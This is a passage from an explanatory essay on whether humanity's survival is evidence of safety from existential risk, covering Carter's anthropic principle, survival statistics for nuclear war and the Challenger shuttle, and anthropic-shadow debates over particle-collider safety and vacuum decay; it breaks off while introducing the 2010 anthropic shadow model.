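# The Anthropic Argument in Debates about Existential Risk: Is Survival Evidence of Safety?

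## What the argument says, and what a safe past ordinarily shows

The anthropic argument about existential risk holds that humanity's survival so far is little or no evidence that humanity is safe, because nobody could have observed the opposite outcome. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument applies most directly to terminal catastrophes, which leave no observers and allow none to arise later. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, calls such events "omnicidal". An everlasting world dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, but people would be alive to observe it, so the argument does not apply. Most of the technical literature concerns natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Outside that literature, people usually raise the argument during disputes.

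One side of the debate points to the poor record of past predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists a century of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation: air war in the 1930s, then radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, a planet too hot for human life, and now artificial intelligence. Civilisation is still here, and the article concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the general pattern. Ryan Briggs, a critic who finds that claims about AI risk closely match messianic prophecy, has made a similar point about religious predictions. Many people have predicted that gods would end the world, and as far as anyone knows they have all been wrong.

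*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written in answer to Briggs, considers several replies. Modern arguments may be better than old ones, there may be specific reasons to fear a specific threat, or the failures of preachers may have no bearing on the accuracy of scientists. The post argues for a different reply, concluding that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." Anyone who estimates the risk of the world ending must exist to do so, which means we were bound to find ourselves in a world that had not ended, whatever the odds were.

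### Carter's principle and the fishing net

The word "anthropic" comes from cosmology. The physicist Brandon Carter suggested the idea at a meeting in Princeton in 1970 and presented it at a 1973 symposium of the International Astronomical Union, which Ellis (2011) records in his *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*. The printed version, Carter's *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), is partly a complaint about the lesson people had drawn from Copernicus. Carter agreed that we should not assume we are at the centre of the universe, but he argued that our position could still be special in some way, since the conditions observers need to exist limit what they can expect to see.

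One of his examples of the principle concerns the rate at which the universe expands. In suitable units, this rate is within a few powers of ten of a number that also appears in the physics of gravity and protons. Some physicists took the match as a sign of exotic new laws, such as a gravitational constant that changes over time. Robert Dicke had pointed out in 1961 that observers should expect the match without any new law. Much earlier in the life of the universe, the heavy elements that life seems to need could not yet have formed, and much later, few stars will still be giving out much energy. Anyone who measures the age of the universe will therefore probably find that it is close to the lifetime of an ordinary star. That lifetime depends on the same number, and the expansion rate follows from the age of the universe.

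Carter called this the weak anthropic principle, because it concerns only where and when observers find themselves. He also stated a strong version, on which the universe must have constants that allow observers at some stage, and he admitted that it was more questionable. The debate about survival needs only the weak version. Carter (1983) later described the useful part of it as the "almost tautological corollary" that people who generalise from what they observe must allow for selection effects. The 1974 paper deals with stars, galaxies and constants of nature, not catastrophes, to which other writers applied the principle.

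Carter came to regret the name "anthropic", since the reasoning applies to observers of any kind, not just humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports this in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), and counts more than thirty "anthropic principles", some with little connection to Carter's. Bostrom starts instead from the simpler idea of a selection effect, using an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is good evidence that the pond holds few small fish if the net picked up fish at random. But if small fish slip through the mesh, the catch is no evidence either way, because the net would have brought up only large fish regardless.

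Three terms from probability theory make the point exact, and the whole debate relies on them. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

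Suppose an angler thinks there is a 10% chance that a pond has only large fish and a 90% chance that half its fish are small. She catches ten, all large. With a fine net, which catches fish of both sizes, that result is certain if the pond has only large fish and has a probability of one in 1,024 (a half multiplied by itself ten times) if half of them are small. The likelihood ratio is 1,024, so her odds go from 1:9 to 1,024:9, and she should be about 99% sure that the pond has only large fish. With a coarse net, which lets small fish escape, the result is certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%.

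She has not learned that there are small fish, either. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a prior unchanged, so if survival is no evidence of safety, it does not follow that the danger is high. Someone who thought extinction unlikely for other reasons may go on thinking so.

An observation selection effect is a selection effect in which the filter is the observer's existence. Bostrom's example is the origin of intelligent life. The fact that intelligent life arose on Earth does not show that it arises easily on planets like Earth, because however rare it is, any beings who ask the question will trace their origin to a planet where it happened. Even a telepathic survey of every civilisation in the cosmos would not help, since all of them would say it happened on their planet. Bostrom adds that the hypotheses that life is common and that life is rare predict our observation equally well only if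 intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under both. If a hypothesis made intelligent life unlikely to arise anywhere, we would expect no observations at all, so the fact that it arose here counts heavily against that hypothesis. Some philosophers also reject Bostrom's description of the evidence and think the question should be why life arose on *this* planet. Both points also apply to arguments about survival.

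Some biases in a record of survivors can be corrected because people remain who can find out what is missing. Bostrom quotes Francis Bacon's story, from 1620, of a man in a temple who is looking at a picture of sailors who made vows to the gods and then escaped shipwreck. The man asks where he can see the ones who made their vows and drowned. The picture leaves them out, but their families and harbour-masters could notice that they were missing. Similarly, investors who study only the long, unbroken records of the London and New York stock exchanges will think too well of shares, but a researcher can correct the error using fragmentary records from exchanges that were wiped out by war. After a terminal catastrophe, nobody would be left to make such a correction.

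### Three claims that run together

Defenders of the anthropic argument tend to slide between three claims. They sound alike, and they need quite different support.

- Survival is no evidence about terminal catastrophes. The evidence here is a single fact, that we exist, and the claim is that the likelihood ratio is 1.
- The historical record understates how often events occur that might have been terminal. The evidence is a count of craters, eruptions or extinctions, and the claim is that the count comes out too low.
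- Failed predictions of doom do not count against new ones. The evidence is the track record of the people who make predictions.

*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the most sweeping version of the claim about survival. It argues that we can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks from having survived them, because the world would look the same to us whether humanity's odds of survival had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

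In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) argues that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but we cannot expect to find traces of one yesterday that would have prevented our existence today. People who estimate the risk from the past will therefore underestimate it. Researchers call both the catastrophes missing from the record and the bias they supposedly cause the "anthropic shadow". Ćirković goes further than saying that survival is uninformative, because he claims to know the direction of the error.

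A person can hold one of these views without the others. Someone might accept that survival is uninformative about an event that kills everybody at once and still trust the crater record for impacts that would kill a tenth of the species. Neither opinion settles how to judge Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist whose 1968 book, according to Palladium, popularised the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse within the 1970s. Many people would have survived to see that collapse if it had happened.

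The slide from one claim to another is easy to see in popular versions of the argument. *We live in the luckiest timeline* moves from worlds that perished to lists of 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory leaks. A commenter objected that none of these incidents would have ended humanity. The author replied that a catastrophe that kills some percentage of people leaves that percentage fewer observers, so a bias remains. But if a tenth of humanity died, the other nine-tenths would still know about it. Losing those observers would do almost nothing to hide the event, so the claim of "basically zero insight" no longer follows.

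*"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, also on LessWrong, makes the same inference in a couple of paragraphs. It starts from the observation that survivors will always find that they survived, and concludes that people underestimate crises of every severity, with larger errors for worse crises. That may be true, but showing it requires a model of how crises affect the number of later observers, not just the fact that the dead observe nothing.

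The doomsday argument is another anthropic argument about extinction, often mentioned alongside the argument from survival. Carter devised it but never published it, the philosopher John Leslie was the first to discuss it in print, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott developed a version independently. It starts from our place in the order of human births, which is roughly the sixty billionth. That place is unremarkable if there will be 200 billion humans in all, but if there will be 200 trillion, everyone alive now belongs to the earliest 0.03%. A person who thinks of herself as a random draw from all humans (the self-sampling assumption) should therefore consider the smaller total, and so an earlier end, more likely than she otherwise would. The review of *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the conclusion as a total of probably no more than several trillion people.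 The doomsday argument thus uses our birth order as evidence of danger, whereas the argument from survival is that our having survived past catastrophes is not evidence of safety. A reader can reject either argument and keep the other, and Bostrom judges the doomsday argument inconclusive.

### What eighty years without nuclear war show

Before asking what the anthropic argument takes away from a safe past, it helps to know how much a safe past shows when no observer effect is involved. Nuclear war is a useful case because people on both sides of the debate expect that even a full exchange would leave survivors. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* cites estimates of around 70% of the world's population dead and still calls this "probably not existential". A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* thinks no Cold War incident could have killed more than a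 quarter of humanity. Palladium describes a hundred million deaths, followed by rebuilding. These figures differ widely and none is backed by much calculation, but in each case someone would survive to record the war. We can therefore use ordinary statistics to judge what is shown by the roughly eighty years since August 1945 in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war.

The simplest model gives every year the same probability *p* of nuclear war and treats the years as independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get an upper limit on *p*, a statistician finds the value that makes this chance one in twenty by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and that of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For eighty years, the rule gives 3.75% a year,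 and the exact solution is 3.7%.

The 3.7% figure means that if the true yearly risk were higher, a record as clean as ours would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is lower, because that would be a posterior probability, which requires a prior. The figure is an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it, and the bound is high, since a risk of 3.7% a year would mean a nuclear war about every 27 years on average.

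The likelihoods of particular rates are more useful. The table takes three possible yearly risks, each with a prior of one third.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Posterior, from a prior of one third | Chance of a war in the next 100 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.45 | 33% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 67% | 10% |

The record nearly excludes a risk of 10% a year. The quiet spell is about two thousand times as probable at 1% as at 10%, so even a convinced pessimist would have to abandon the higher estimate. But the record hardly separates 1% from 0.1%, where the likelihood ratio is only about 2. That difference matters a great deal for planning. As the last column shows, a nuclear war in the coming century is more likely than not at 1% a year, but has a one-in-ten chance at 0.1%. It would take some 330 years of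 peace to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 between those two rates, and about 3,000 years to bring the 95% ceiling down to 0.1%.

So a sceptic goes well beyond the evidence in concluding, from eighty years without nuclear war, that the risk is negligible. This criticism does not rely on anthropic reasoning. The same arithmetic also counts against the view that eighty safe years show nothing.

The final estimate depends heavily on the prior, so two people with the same record and respectable methods can differ by a factor of three. Averaging over the posteriors in the table gives a risk of about 0.4% for the coming year. Someone who began by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely would use Laplace's rule of succession, which here gives 1/82, or about 1.2%.

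The result also depends on what counts as a trial. If wars start only out of crises, calm years should not count. If the 42 nuclear close calls are the trials instead, the 95% ceiling is about 7% *per close call*, and the yearly risk depends on how many more there will be. Treating years as independent is also a generous assumption, because governments, weapons and warning systems change little from one year to the next.

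Richard Feynman ran into the same limits when he served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last one and brought every crew home. The probability of that record is 0.79 on the engineers' figure and almost 1 on the managers' figure. The likelihood ratio is therefore less than 1.3, far too small to settle a thousandfold disagreement. Feynman remarked that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, tests would yield only a string of perfect flights, from which one could infer no more than an upper limit on the risk that falls as the string gets longer.

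Feynman looked beyond the shuttle's safe flights to a larger class of similar cases, nearly 2,900 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets. Of these, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early errors of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. He also looked for evidence of danger in the flights that had ended safely. If the risk is not tiny, he argued, a reasonable number of flights will also show faults and near failures. On the shuttle, the rubber seals in the booster rockets had been coming back eroded. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quotes him describing the accident as the last in a sequence with "warning after warning after warning".

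### When conditions change

The rule of three assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* objects to this step in the optimist's reasoning, the inference from the past rate of disasters to the future rate. The objection is good, but it belongs to ordinary statistics and would apply equally to accidents in a factory.

A clean record is compatible with a recent rise in risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 0.1% a year for sixty years and then 3% a year for the latest twenty. The chance of getting through all eighty years without a war is 0.51, compared with 0.45 under a steady yearly risk of 1%. The record therefore fits the history with the recent jump slightly better, although the present danger in that history is three times as great. A clean record limits the sum of the yearly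 risks over the whole period, which can hardly have been much more than 3 (300%). It gives no information on how that total was spread across the years, which a planner would need to know to estimate next year's risk.

Feynman describes this kind of mistake in the appendix. Managers had seen the seals erode and approved further flights because the earlier ones had come back safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where a safe first shot is "little comfort for the next". When the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, the managers spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, and that it might well be worse next time.

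How much a safe past shows depends on what one knew before. Suppose a spectator at a game of Russian roulette will see the result whether or not the player survives. She knows that the revolver has six chambers and thinks it equally likely to hold one round or five. The player pulls the trigger and lives. This has a probability of 5/6 if there is one round and 1/6 if there are five, a likelihood ratio of 5, so her confidence that there is only one round should rise from 1/2 to 5/6. If the player spins the cylinder again, her estimate of the chance that the next pull kills him drops from 50% to about 28%, which is still very high. Had she known from the start that the gun held a single round, the safe pull would have taught her nothing, and her estimate would have stayed at one in six. If someone adds rounds between turns, the safe pull is evidence only about how the gun was loaded before.

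Change can also reduce a risk. Palladium credits air scrubbers, waste treatment and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals with removing dangers that once alarmed the public, and nuclear arsenals are much smaller than they were at the height of the Cold War. An old record may therefore overstate a present risk as easily as understate it. Telling which has happened requires evidence about the hazard itself, because the number of years without a disaster doesn't show how the risk has changed.

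A new danger is the extreme case because it has no record. When *n* is zero, the chance of a clean record is 1 at every possible rate, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the rule of three gives no upper limit. Humanity's long experience with plagues and volcanoes, or its shorter experience with nuclear weapons, is evidence about a new technology only if the technology resembles them in the respects that matter, and people can dispute whether it does. NASA officials, for example, refused to count the failures of unmanned rockets when estimating the shuttle's risk. They argued that a vehicle with a crew must necessarily have a probability of success close to 1, and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, not far from what the engineers had estimated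 from their knowledge of the parts.

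## The claim that survival is no evidence about events that leave no observers

At full strength, the anthropic argument is that survival carries no information about how often terminal catastrophes happen. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A terminal catastrophe leaves no observers and allows none to arise later.
2. So every observer will find a past without a terminal catastrophe, however often such catastrophes happen.
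3. So the finding that our past contains none is equally probable whatever the true rate.
4. So the finding does not favour any rate over any other.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 follows from it as long as the catastrophe destroys everyone who might have recorded it. Step 4 follows from step 3, since the likelihood ratio is then 1. Step 3 is disputed. By step 2, if a planet has observers, they are certain to find no such catastrophe in its past, but the more often catastrophes strike, the less likely a planet is to last long enough to have observers. Step 3 therefore follows from step 2 only if one assumes from the start that observers exist, so that their existence does not count as evidence.

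That choice makes an enormous difference. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) suggest that our being alive does not seem to rule out a sterilising catastrophe every 10,000 years in the average region of the cosmos, in which case our planet has been extremely lucky. Their shorter version in *Nature* gives a figure of 1,000 years and adds a condition. As Thomas quotes it, if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, Earth's survival for that long gives no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis with 99% confidence. But if catastrophes strike at random once every 1,000 years on average, a given region's probability of surviving 4.6 billion years is e^(−4,600,000), a decimal point followed by nearly two million zeros. Those who reject step 3 will take this as an overwhelming refutation of the hypothesis, while those who accept it will say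 that survival does not count against the hypothesis at all.

### Cosmic rays and the safety of colliders

Physicists met this problem in practice when they had to show that particle colliders were safe. A collider brings beams of particles close to the speed of light and smashes them together, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a tiny space. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe three disasters that people feared might follow:

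- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough disturbance might then create a bubble of "true vacuum", which would expand at the speed of light and leave a universe apparently unfit for any kind of life.
- **Strangelets.** These are hypothetical small lumps of "strange matter", which contains a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. A dangerous one would convert the atomic nuclei it met into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.
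- **Black holes.** A microscopic black hole might fail to evaporate and gradually swallow the planet.

The standard reply is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already collide with each other and with planets and stars, often at energies far beyond those of any collider. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this fact in *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983), which asked whether a future accelerator could set off vacuum decay. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recalls that they concluded there was no need to worry, because many collisions between pairs of the most energetic cosmic rays had already taken place in our past light cone. This is the region of space and time from which something travelling no faster than light could have reached us by now.

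Their argument is that nature has produced far more of the relevant collisions than any collider will, and that none of those collisions started a catastrophe. Only the second claim is open to the anthropic objection.

In 2000 Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated the calculation for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They estimated that about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies had occurred in our past light cone, whereas the collider would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^−36 on the probability that the collider would trigger vacuum decay. The collider would use gold, and nuclei that heavy are much rarer in cosmic rays, so the bound for gold is weaker, at 2 × 10^−26. Both figures assume that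 none of the natural collisions triggered a decay. Following Hut and Rees, the reviewers justify this assumption by saying that "our existence is evidence" of it, an inference that anyone who accepts step 3 must reject.

Eight years later, CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and its safety group reviewed the same dangers. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the collider's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. These collisions are equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, "and the planet still exists". For the Sun the number is about a billion, and for all the stars in the visible universe about 10^31. The reviewers argued that if cosmic rays could create vacuum bubbles, the bubbles would have consumed large parts of the visible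 universe several billion years ago. They inferred from the universe's continued existence that cosmic rays do not create such bubbles.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, objected to all of this. They hold that we should have no confidence in a probability estimated from history when the event would certainly extinguish humanity, because the bias given by their formula then grows without limit. Vacuum decay is their prime example. They conclude that Hut and Rees's argument should give us "no comfort" and that estimates based on the existence of the Earth and Moon are "completely unreliable" for this purpose. They also say that CERN's reviewers repeated the mistake by appealing to the age of the solar system.

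Ćirković and colleagues present Hut and Rees's 1983 argument as an inference from the survival of the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, while Hut and the Brookhaven reviewers describe a count of collisions throughout our past light cone. The difference does not help Hut and Rees with vacuum decay, because a bubble that started anywhere in that light cone would have reached us and left nobody to count collisions.

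Ćirković and colleagues accept the comparison between natural and artificial collisions, but on its own it shows only that a collider adds little to whatever danger nature already poses. Suppose that cosmic rays set off vacuum decay in our region once every 10,000 years on average, and that a collider adds a thousandth to that rate. The added risk would be small beside the natural one, but it would still be a one in ten million chance each year of killing everybody. In a population of six billion, that is equivalent to an average of 600 deaths a year. A safety case therefore also requires an upper limit on the natural rate.

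### Evidence from the Moon and old stars

For strangelets and black holes, people can get such a limit by looking at other bodies. Step 2, that every observer finds a clean past, covers only catastrophes the observer could not have survived. If a strangelet had converted the Moon or a distant star, people on Earth could still be alive to notice.

Jaffe and colleagues used evidence of this kind against strangelets. Over the Moon's life, about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface at energies that matched an earlier Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. This argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray that strikes the Moon produces fast-moving debris, which might break up before it could do harm, while a head-on collision in a collider can leave debris almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this gap in *Will relativistic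 heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some of the strangelets from these collisions would be slow enough to survive and end up inside newly forming stars. A dangerous strangelet would then destroy its star in an explosion like a supernova, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years.

CERN's reviewers applied similar reasoning to black holes. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast, electrically neutral black hole. If such black holes could destroy a planet quickly, they would also destroy these stars quickly, but the stars that astronomers observe are too old for that. The anthropic objection does not apply to this evidence, because the age of a white dwarf hundreds of light years away does not depend on whether anyone on Earth survived. Ćirković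 and colleagues list all three disasters before making their objection, and they warn of errors in the CERN study without limiting the warning to one disaster, but their argument applies to vacuum decay.

They also accept that other kinds of knowledge can protect an estimate from the bias. Even a complete history of the Earth, they say, would not show how likely a black hole is to destroy it tomorrow. But astronomers know roughly how many stars and collapsed objects are in our part of the galaxy and how their masses vary, so they can estimate the danger without relying on Earth's survival.

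The evidence from the Moon and stars also has ordinary weaknesses. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) notes that the lunar evidence gives no useful limit if dangerous strangelets come only from collisions between two nuclei as heavy as gold, because such collisions are too rare on the Moon. The evidence from supernovae fails if the strangelets last for more than about a millionth of a second but less than about a million years. Those made in a collider could then destroy the Earth, while almost all those made in space would decay before reaching a star. Kent did not think these possibilities likely, but he argued that every such limit relies on some theoretical assumption, and that nobody should quote a risk of one in a hundred million without being at least that sure of the assumptions.

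Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also doubts that the limits were low enough. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had put the risk from ten years of the Brookhaven collider at less than 2 × 10^−8. Kent multiplies this by a population of six billion to get an upper limit of 120 expected deaths, and he thinks that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. As he stresses, the figure is a bound and not an estimate, and if current theory is right the true risk is zero. But a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk that high. This objection does not depend on observation selection effects.

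### What the date of Earth's formation shows

Tegmark and Bostrom accept that our survival is no direct evidence of safety, and look for other evidence that would put an upper limit on the rate of natural catastrophes. They assume that catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate. If the average wait for one is τ, the probability that a place gets through a time *t* unharmed is e^(−*t*/τ). They aim to show that τ is large.

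Survival cannot bias evidence from objects whose destruction would have left us alive. If any planet from Mercury to Neptune had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, astronomers could detect the remnant by its pull on the other planets, so they can tell that this has not happened in the past 4.6 billion years. There could still be a selection effect if the collapse of a neighbouring planet released particles that went on to destroy the Earth, since observers would then find only intact neighbours. Planets around other stars help to address this problem. Astronomers have seen some of them block part of their stars' light, which a collapsed planet would be too small to do. Stars more than ten billion years old are even better evidence, because a star's gravity would capture the dangerous particles more readily than a planet's would.

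None of these checks works for vacuum decay. Its bubble expands at the speed of light, so light from a dying star would arrive together with the bubble, leaving nobody time to see that the star had gone. Every observer would therefore see a sky full of intact stars whether vacuum decay was common or rare. Astronomers could detect a slower chain reaction, because they would see dark spheres in the sky where the destruction had spread but had not yet reached us.

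For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would last long, and most civilisations would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Although every observer must find that her region has survived, she could have found that her planet formed early. The date can therefore favour one value of τ over another even for someone who accepts step 3.

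To quantify this, they use other researchers' estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang. The estimate allows for the slow build-up of heavy elements and for damage from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation. They multiply the number of planets that formed at time *t* by e^(−*t*/τ), the probability that the region was still intact, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the distribution of formation dates that observers would find for each value of τ.

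If τ is one billion years, a planet that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang is about 60 times less likely to have survived than one that formed after 5 billion years, because of the 4.1-billion-year difference. If τ is ten billion years, it is only 1.5 times less likely. Nobody knows how long life usually takes to evolve on a planet, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The model gives early and late planets the same range of times for life to evolve, so this reduces the chances of both by the same factor, which cancels out in the rescaling.

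Tegmark and Bostrom then calculate the probability that an observer's planet formed as late as ours or later. It is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. Their main conclusion uses the 0.1% threshold: natural catastrophes that sterilise a planet come at most about once in a billion years. They therefore reject their starting hypothesis of a catastrophe every 10,000 years. Anyone who cites the paper to show that we know nothing about such dangers leaves out this conclusion.

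Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge that their model is rough. The rate of catastrophes may have varied over time, the planet-formation estimate could shift the results by about 20%, and the amounts of cosmic radiation and matter differ a little from one region to another. They expect a better calculation to change the limits only modestly. The astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out a refinement that would strengthen the limits. A bubble could start anywhere in a place's past light cone, whose volume in space and time grows roughly as the fourth power of the place's age. The chance of survival then falls off as e^(−(*t*/τ)^4), much more sharply than in the simple model, which makes a planet's late formation more surprising.

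Tegmark and Bostrom then apply their limit on natural catastrophes to colliders, using the accepted comparison between the two. On their reading of the Brookhaven report, natural events would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders. If the natural rate is at most one in a billion per year, the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion (10^−12) per year. With six billion people alive, this bound amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, well below the one death a year that Kent's test requires it to stay under. But the bound is a thousand times too high to meet his stricter standard of 10^−15 per year. Kent derived that standard from British rules on radioactive waste, which aimed for a risk of no more than one in a million per year where an accident might kill about five people, and scaled it to the whole population.

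The method does not extend to dangers that humans create. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear annihilation, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology because such disasters become possible only after someone develops the technology. Ćirković and colleagues put artificial intelligence in the same group. The Earth's formation date is not evidence about how dangerous a new invention is. Colliders are an exception only because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. A new technology without a natural counterpart has too short a record for step 3 to matter much.

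### Thomas's shorter route

Thomas argues that this detour was unnecessary. He says Tegmark and Bostrom take it as given that observers evolved here, and use only the late formation of the Earth as evidence about τ. But the fact that observers evolved here is also evidence about τ, because they could do so only if our region had escaped vacuum decay for a very long time.

He includes all the evidence in one calculation: no vacuum decay has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, the Earth formed after about 9.1 billion of those years, and observers took about 4.5 billion more to appear. In Tegmark and Bostrom's model, the times that planets and observers take to appear do not depend on the rate of vacuum decay. The probability of all the evidence is therefore the probability of surviving 13.7 billion years, e^(−13.7/τ) with τ in billions of years, multiplied by a factor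 that is the same for every τ. That factor cancels when one compares two values of τ, which leaves the plain calculation from survival that Tegmark and Bostrom had set out to avoid.

This probability falls to 5% when τ is a little over 4.5 billion years, which is 13.7 billion years divided by 3 (the rule of three again). Thomas gives only this limit, but the others can be calculated from the same formula.

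| Confidence | Lower limit on τ from Earth's late formation (Tegmark and Bostrom) | Lower limit on τ from plain survival (Thomas's formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | about 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | about 3 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | about 2 billion years |

Treating survival itself as evidence gives limits almost twice as strong and requires no model of how planets form. Whether this is legitimate depends on step 3. Thomas asks how probable it is that *this* region survived. Tegmark and Bostrom ask what observers would find in whichever regions survived, which is the natural question if one thinks the universe is so large that some regions would have survived whatever the decay rate. Thomas argues against step 3 on general grounds that do not depend on the physics of the vacuum.

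The choice between the methods hardly matters for collider safety, because a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties, and both methods imply that a natural catastrophe in the next thousand years is extremely unlikely. The choice would matter more if the Earth had formed early. Someone who accepted step 3 would then have no good evidence from astronomy against frequent vacuum decay, while Thomas could still cite 13.7 billion years without it.

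The choice also affects how one judges the original safety reports. Ord and colleagues treat the selection effect as a proven flaw in an important argument, and observe that the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw. They use the episode to warn more generally about very small probabilities. A report's figure is the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*, so one must also account for the chance that the argument is wrong and disaster follows. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. By their count, the strangelet calculation of Dar, De Rújula and Heinz has around 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each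 step would give a 0.3% chance that the calculation fails.

If Thomas is right, the Brookhaven reviewers were entitled to treat our existence as evidence that no vacuum decay had occurred, and their argument did not have this particular flaw. The wider warning would still hold without this example. It also applies to Tegmark and Bostrom's bound, because that correction relies on both anthropic reasoning and a complicated model of planet formation, as Ord and colleagues point out.

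A safety case can also rest on physical theory instead of survival. Jaffe and colleagues thought theory was enough to exclude dangerous strangelets, and treated the evidence from the Moon and stars as a supplement. For vacuum decay, they found it hard to give a compelling limit from theory alone, so they relied on cosmic rays. They therefore relied most on survival in the one case where the anthropic objection applies.

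More recent work has begun to fill that gap. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, starts from the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Under the standard theory of particle physics, this field seems to have a lower-energy state at very high values. He finds that around a thousand Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field, could trigger vacuum decay if they overlapped in one place. The chance that a high-energy collision produces that arrangement is exponentially small, with a suppression comparable to that of vacuum decay without a trigger. Strumia concludes that cosmic-ray collisions are safe, even though he thinks that counting them where cosmic rays originate probably gives a number tens of orders of magnitude higher than the usual estimates. People on either side of the dispute over step 3 can use this calculation if they trust the standard theory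 at energies far beyond any that colliders have tested.

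## The claim that the historical record understates dangerous events

Most natural disasters that could have ended humanity would not have been certain to do so. A large enough eruption or asteroid impact might kill everyone, or it might leave survivors whose descendants later find the ash or the crater. The record therefore contains some of these events, which researchers can count. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this count is too low because nobody would have survived the worst cases to record them, and they offer a formula for the size of the error.

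### The 2010 model

The model uses two probabilities. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some period of the past, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives if it does. Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption on the scale of the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which they say may have reduced the human population to around 1,000. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

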